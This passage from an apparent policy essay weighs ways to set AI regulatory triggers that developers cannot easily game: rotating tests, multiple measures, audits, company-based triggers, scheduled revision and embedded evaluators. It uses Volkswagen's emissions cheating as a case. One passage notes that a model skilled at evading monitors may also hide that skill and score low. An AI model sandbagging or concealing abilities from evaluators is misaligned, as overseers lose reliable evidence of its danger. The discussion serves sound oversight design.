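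Some of what a regulator wants may have no measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for one measured task draws effort away from tasks that nobody measures. In one version of their model, a worker on a fixed wage will put in a certain amount of effort and divide it between two tasks as the employer asks. If the employer pays a bonus for the first task, the worker puts all of that effort into it. When both tasks are essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the first task well.

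A safety team of ten people might spend half its time on legally required tests and half investigating odd behaviour that no test covers. If a poor result on the required tests can delay a product by months, the company will want all ten people working on those tests full time. This is an argument for attaching milder consequences to test scores, or for requiring companies to protect some staff time for open-ended work.

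### Recalibrating until the trigger settles

Officials could avoid estimating developers' costs by setting a trigger, collecting the data that result and resetting it. They would then need to know whether the resetting ever stops. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do and so spoils the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published.

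Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. They proved that repeated refitting settles if

ε < γ/β

ε is how far the data move when the rule changes, β is how strongly a change in the data affects the fitted rule, and γ is how sharply the fit worsens away from its best point. Each refit multiplies the distance from the final rule by at most εβ/γ.

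Suppose a regulator always sets the new trigger, expressed as a power of ten, at 10 + 0.6 × the old one, where 0.6 is the response factor. Starting from 26, which means 10²⁶ operations, the trigger moves to 25.6, 25.36 and 25.22, and eventually settles at 25, because each revision leaves 60 per cent of the remaining distance. With a response factor of 1, the revisions never get smaller. A rule of "the old trigger minus 0.4", for example, gives 25.6, 25.2, 24.8 and so on without end. With a factor of 1.2, a trigger that starts away from 25 can move further from it at each revision. The rule −5 + 1.2 × the old trigger would leave a trigger of 25 unchanged, but from 26 it gives 26.2, 26.44 and 26.73.

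The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction replaces assumptions about what people want with assumptions about how smoothly they respond. Assuming a smooth response suits a bank with a million customers better than a regulator with six developers. In the compute example, the developer that wants a capability of 2.8 stays just under a trigger of 0.91 but crosses one of 0.89, and then goes back to its preferred *k* of 1.4. Lowering the trigger by 0.02 triples its training compute. Such a jump can keep the regulator's curve from settling even if the average response is mild.

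Developers may also respond slowly. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that different groups learn about and adapt to a rule at different speeds, so the data may keep shifting even when the rule doesn't change. A review after one year might record only the response of companies with large legal departments.

Even a trigger that settles may fail to catch the models it targets. In the compute example, an official who saw an average capability of 2.5 at the trigger lowered it from 1 to 0.8, hoping to catch every model above 2. If the official repeats the calculation with each year's data, the trigger moves to 0.76 and settles at 0.75. Developers with capabilities between 1.5 and 2.5 then all stay at the trigger. Their average is 2, as the official's line predicts, so the official sees no reason to change the trigger. Yet half of the models there are above 2 and escape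 the duty. A trigger of 0.5 would have caught every model above 2.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such settled rules to echo chambers because the data these rules produce never contradict them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can match the outcomes it causes and still perform worse than every alternative. A regulator therefore has to examine some of the models that a trigger lets through, rather than judge the trigger by how well its predictions fit.

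### What each design costs a developer to distort

The table applies the same yardstick to six practical designs.

| Design | Cheapest way to distort it | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret or rotating tests | Practise on similar questions | The cost of new practice for each version |
| Several measures at once | Distort every measure that could trigger a duty | The sum of the separate costs |
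| Random audits | Report falsely and hope to escape | The chance of detection times the penalty |
| Triggers based on the company | Split or shrink the business | Sales, staff or investors |
| Scheduled revision | Influence the data behind the next trigger | Time, if it holds back its best models |
| Evaluators with inside access | Hide plans from people in the building | The openness its own staff need to work |

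### Secret and rotating tests

Rotating a test's questions makes it harder to practise for. Suppose a developer can raise its score by improving its model, which takes 10 units of effort, or by practising for one version of the test, which takes 3. Practising takes less effort if the test never changes. But if the regulator uses four versions in four years, practising for all four takes 12 units, and improving the model becomes the better choice. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a formal model by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over to later rounds and gaming does not. This lets the evaluator encourage more kinds of useful effort than it could in a single round.

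Secrecy alone is less dependable. Hardt and colleagues reject it as a robust solution, as do Kleinberg and Raghavan, because outsiders can work out a rule from the decisions it produces. Suppose a regulator sets a secret threshold, between 0 and 100, above which a duty applies. A developer that can adjust its model's score and learns only whether each version is above or below the threshold can find it to within a point in seven submissions. Secrecy also favours companies with inside knowledge, such as those that have hired a former tester.

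The legal problem may be more serious still. With a secret test, unlike with a compute trigger, a developer learns whether a law covers its model only after building it, and a court may ask how anyone could have complied with an unknown requirement. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by publishing the subjects, the scoring method and the trigger, and keeping only the questions secret, as driving examiners do.

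Neither secrecy nor rotation prevents a low score from weak elicitation, so someone other than the developer still has to run the test.

### Several measures and Kaplan's proposal

Using several measures helps only if the rule combines them properly. Suppose that distorting three measures would cost a developer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the duty costs 0.25. If the duty applies when any one measure is high, the developer has to distort all three to avoid it, which costs 0.6, so complying is cheaper. If the duty applies only when all three are high, the developer can avoid it by distorting the first measure for 0.1. However, the stricter rule produces more false alarms. If each measure gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, independently, at least one will do so 14 per cent of the time.

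The measures should also have different weak points. Kaplan, whose objections to limits on loss led him to propose a set of measures instead, wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. As oaoage summarises the proposal, Anthropic will track:

- models' overall capability
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research

It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

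The set covers some of what pretraining loss misses. A company that moves chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning will still show a rise in overall capability, and one that keeps its best model for internal research should show a larger speed-up. Faking low overall capability in public would be expensive, because customers choose models partly on their scores.

A model's ability to evade monitoring is much easier to understate. No customer pays for it, so the developer loses nothing by testing it weakly. A model that is good at deceiving monitors may also be good at hiding that skill, so a low score is least trustworthy where the danger is greatest. A company under pressure could also lower its reported research speed-up by relabelling tasks, and weak elicitation could lower both the capability and the evasion scores. Kaplan's three indicators are a clear improvement on loss alone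 for voluntary use, but someone outside the company would need to collect at least two of them if they were used as a legal trigger.

Sharing data with competitors adds some protection, because a rival's researchers can judge whether a figure is plausible and have a reason to complain about a false one. They have less reason to complain about a lenient method that benefits every company.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

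The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the clearest example of the value of a second, independent measurement. American regulators tested new diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving cycle. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The cars fully controlled their nitrogen oxide emissions during tests but mostly did not control them on the road.

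In 2013 a small West Virginia University team, working for a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they drove around California. Two were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard, so neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

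The team published its results in 2014, and California's regulator began its own investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the update helped little. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software.

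Volkswagen could pass the laboratory test by changing its software, but passing the road test would have required cars that were cleaner in ordinary driving, which would have meant worse fuel economy, worse performance or higher costs. The road test also had no official role, so the company had not prepared for it. European regulators later made road tests compulsory, which gives carmakers a reason to study which routes and temperatures count.

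For AI, the nearest equivalent is to test the model customers use, or study what it does for them, and compare the results with the developer's own tests. This can also reveal when a developer has adapted without misreporting anything. In the compute example, every reported figure was correct, but a capability test would have found 2.8 where the old line predicted 2.0.

The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive a car that anyone could buy, but AI testers may have less freedom. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe how an AI company offered a prominent American law school a contract that banned any "test or review" of the product. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. Federal agencies are better protected, because the Office of Management and Budget's procurement guidance tells them to keep their ability to test what they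 buy. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so outside tests don't cover the systems a company keeps for itself.

### Random audits

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the game between Jury and Contestant. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can get accepted by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by lying about assets, which costs 0.2. A liar gains 1 if the lie succeeds and loses 1 if caught, so getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off. If the lender catches 5 per cent of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies. If it catches 40 per cent, the expected cost is 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20 per cent, where lying and earning the credential both cost 0.6.

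Monitoring deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating. New York's fines are too small to meet this condition when the gain is large. If audits caught one false report in five, a first fine of $1 million would amount to an expected $200,000, and even certain detection would not deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million by lying. Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $10 billion would face an expected fine of $60 million at the same detection rate. Damage to a company's reputation adds to both figures.

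Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best level is just enough to deter cheating. They also find that an auditor who does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than is best for society. A regulator short of engineers is also tempted to rely on harsh penalties and few checks.

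Checking reported figures won't catch a developer that truthfully reports a model just under the trigger, so a regulator should also test the capability of a random sample of models below it. These tests would provide evidence of whether a trigger that seems settled is missing capable models.

### Triggers based on the company

Attaching a trigger to a model gives the developer a reason to change the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that such triggers also weaken as more capability comes from outside the model. They report that a new way of combining many answers let Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Neither improvement would have shown up in a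 count of training compute. The complements they suggest include governing the organisation that provides the models.

A company-based trigger might cover every developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, whatever the size of its models. A large developer can redesign a training run for little money, but shrinking the company to avoid the trigger would be expensive. It could try to split itself into several firms, which is why California includes affiliates when it calculates a developer's revenue.

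In California and New York, the heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed both the compute trigger and the revenue trigger, so a company with billions in revenue could avoid them by keeping every model below 10²⁶ operations. A law that applied to companies above either trigger would prevent this, but it would also cover large firms whose models are harmless.

Company-based triggers miss small firms with unusually efficient methods and anyone who builds a dangerous system around a model that is free to download. They also don't measure how capable a model is. They are best used to decide whose models to examine, while model-based measures cover everyone else. Goemans and colleagues likewise want to supplement model-level rules, not replace them.

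Regulators could also measure how a whole company uses its computing. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosures, research on capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's compute in normal times and 20 per cent during a slowdown. They think strict auditing could achieve an error of around 6 per cent, and a regulator could tell the two apart even with that error. It would have much more trouble detecting that a company had promised 20 per cent and used 25.

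### Revising the trigger on a schedule

*The governance misspecification problem*, a legal article about rules that rely on poor proxies, describes American export controls on "supercomputers". In 1991 the government defined these as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. On average, the threshold roughly doubled every year.

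By then engineers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006. Revising a threshold can keep it in step with steady progress, but doesn't help once what it measures no longer tracks the danger.

Legal procedure slows revision too. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. They can move faster for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for its tighter chip controls. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But Nvidia had been selling its redesigned chips for about a year. The same article reports that the periodic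 reviews many American laws require often become a formality.

Fast revision also burdens developers that follow the rules. They order chips and plan training runs long in advance, and if the trigger may change at any time, they may delay the investment or plan for the strictest version they can imagine. Announcing the revision dates and the formula in advance reduces this uncertainty, but developers will then study the formula, so a good one relies on data they can't easily change.

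The result also depends on which data the official uses. In the compute example, using the average capability at the trigger led to a settled value of 0.75, which missed half the models there that it should have caught. If the official instead uses the most capable model found at the trigger, successive revisions lower the trigger from 1 to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, until it settles at 0.5. That is the value the regulator would have chosen if it had known the developers' costs from the start. This method requires testing models just below the trigger, and it works less well if one unusually efficient developer sets the figure for everybody.

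### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators inside a company can learn why it made a decision. If a developer stops a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the official figure is the same whether it ran out of budget or wanted to stay under a regulatory threshold, but its planning documents and meetings may show why it stopped. Inside evaluators can also see unreleased models, abandoned versions and how much effort went into each test. To mislead them for long, a company would have to keep its real plans out of the records its own engineers rely on, and trust many employees not to talk.

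Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators this autumn. It says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI performs. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. He wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced development.

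For now, this access depends on the developer's consent. A company that invites evaluators can choose them, limit what they publish or decline to renew the arrangement. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence about faster research, but could not publish that evidence. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften criticism without being asked. Ho and colleagues regard independence and funding as the central institutional problems for AI evaluation generally, and both are harder to solve when the evaluator works in the developer's offices.

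A law could require access, let a public body choose and pay the evaluators, and give regulators the full findings even when the public sees a redacted version. The company could then no longer end the arrangement after a bad report, but it would have a new reason to be careful about what it wrote down. Engineers who expect a regulator to read their planning documents may discuss the trigger by telephone instead, so the records would become less informative once they carried legal weight. Evaluators would do better to rely more on evidence the company needs for its own work, such as logs of training runs and the results its researchers use to choose the next run.
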